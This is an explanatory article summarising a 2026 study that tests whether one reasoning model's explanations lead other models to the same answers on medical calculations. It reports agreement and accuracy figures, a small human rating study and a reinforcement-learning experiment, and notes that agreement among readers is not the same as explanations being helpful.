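Testing explanations on people is slow, so researchers sometimes use other models as readers. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning to other models and checked whether those models reached the same answer. They first had another model remove any direct statements of the answer from the reasoning. The five models tested had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers did not train a student model on human-written or model-written rationales for this test.

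On 100 medical calculations, pairs of models agreed 25% of the time without shared reasoning and up to 66% of the time with it. Some of that agreement was on wrong answers. The effect on accuracy depended on which model supplied the reasoning. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 14% with its own reasoning to 34% with QwQ-32B's. But the accuracy of DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the two largest models, fell from 41% to 25% when it received reasoning from the seven-billion-parameter OpenThinker.

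People read explanations differently from models. A second model can process thousands of tokens without getting tired, and it may share the training data and mistakes of the model that wrote the explanation. A doctor might lose track of the same text halfway through, or reject it because a dose looks wrong. Agreement among readers also doesn't show that an explanation helps them, since one that leads every reader to the same wrong answer would get a perfect score for consistency.

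Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate some of the reasoning. Their ratings followed agreement between models more closely than accuracy. The study compared only four sources of reasoning, and the participants didn't use the reasoning to do the calculations, partly because many lacked the medical expertise. If the pattern holds more widely, choosing explanations by how much people like them could favour persuasive ones over correct ones.

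Training can make readers of a model's explanations agree more often without making the explanations more helpful. In one study, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Other models that read its reasoning then agreed with one another 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their average accuracy was 29%, compared with 30% before. After the same training on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and readers' accuracy from 25% to 44%.
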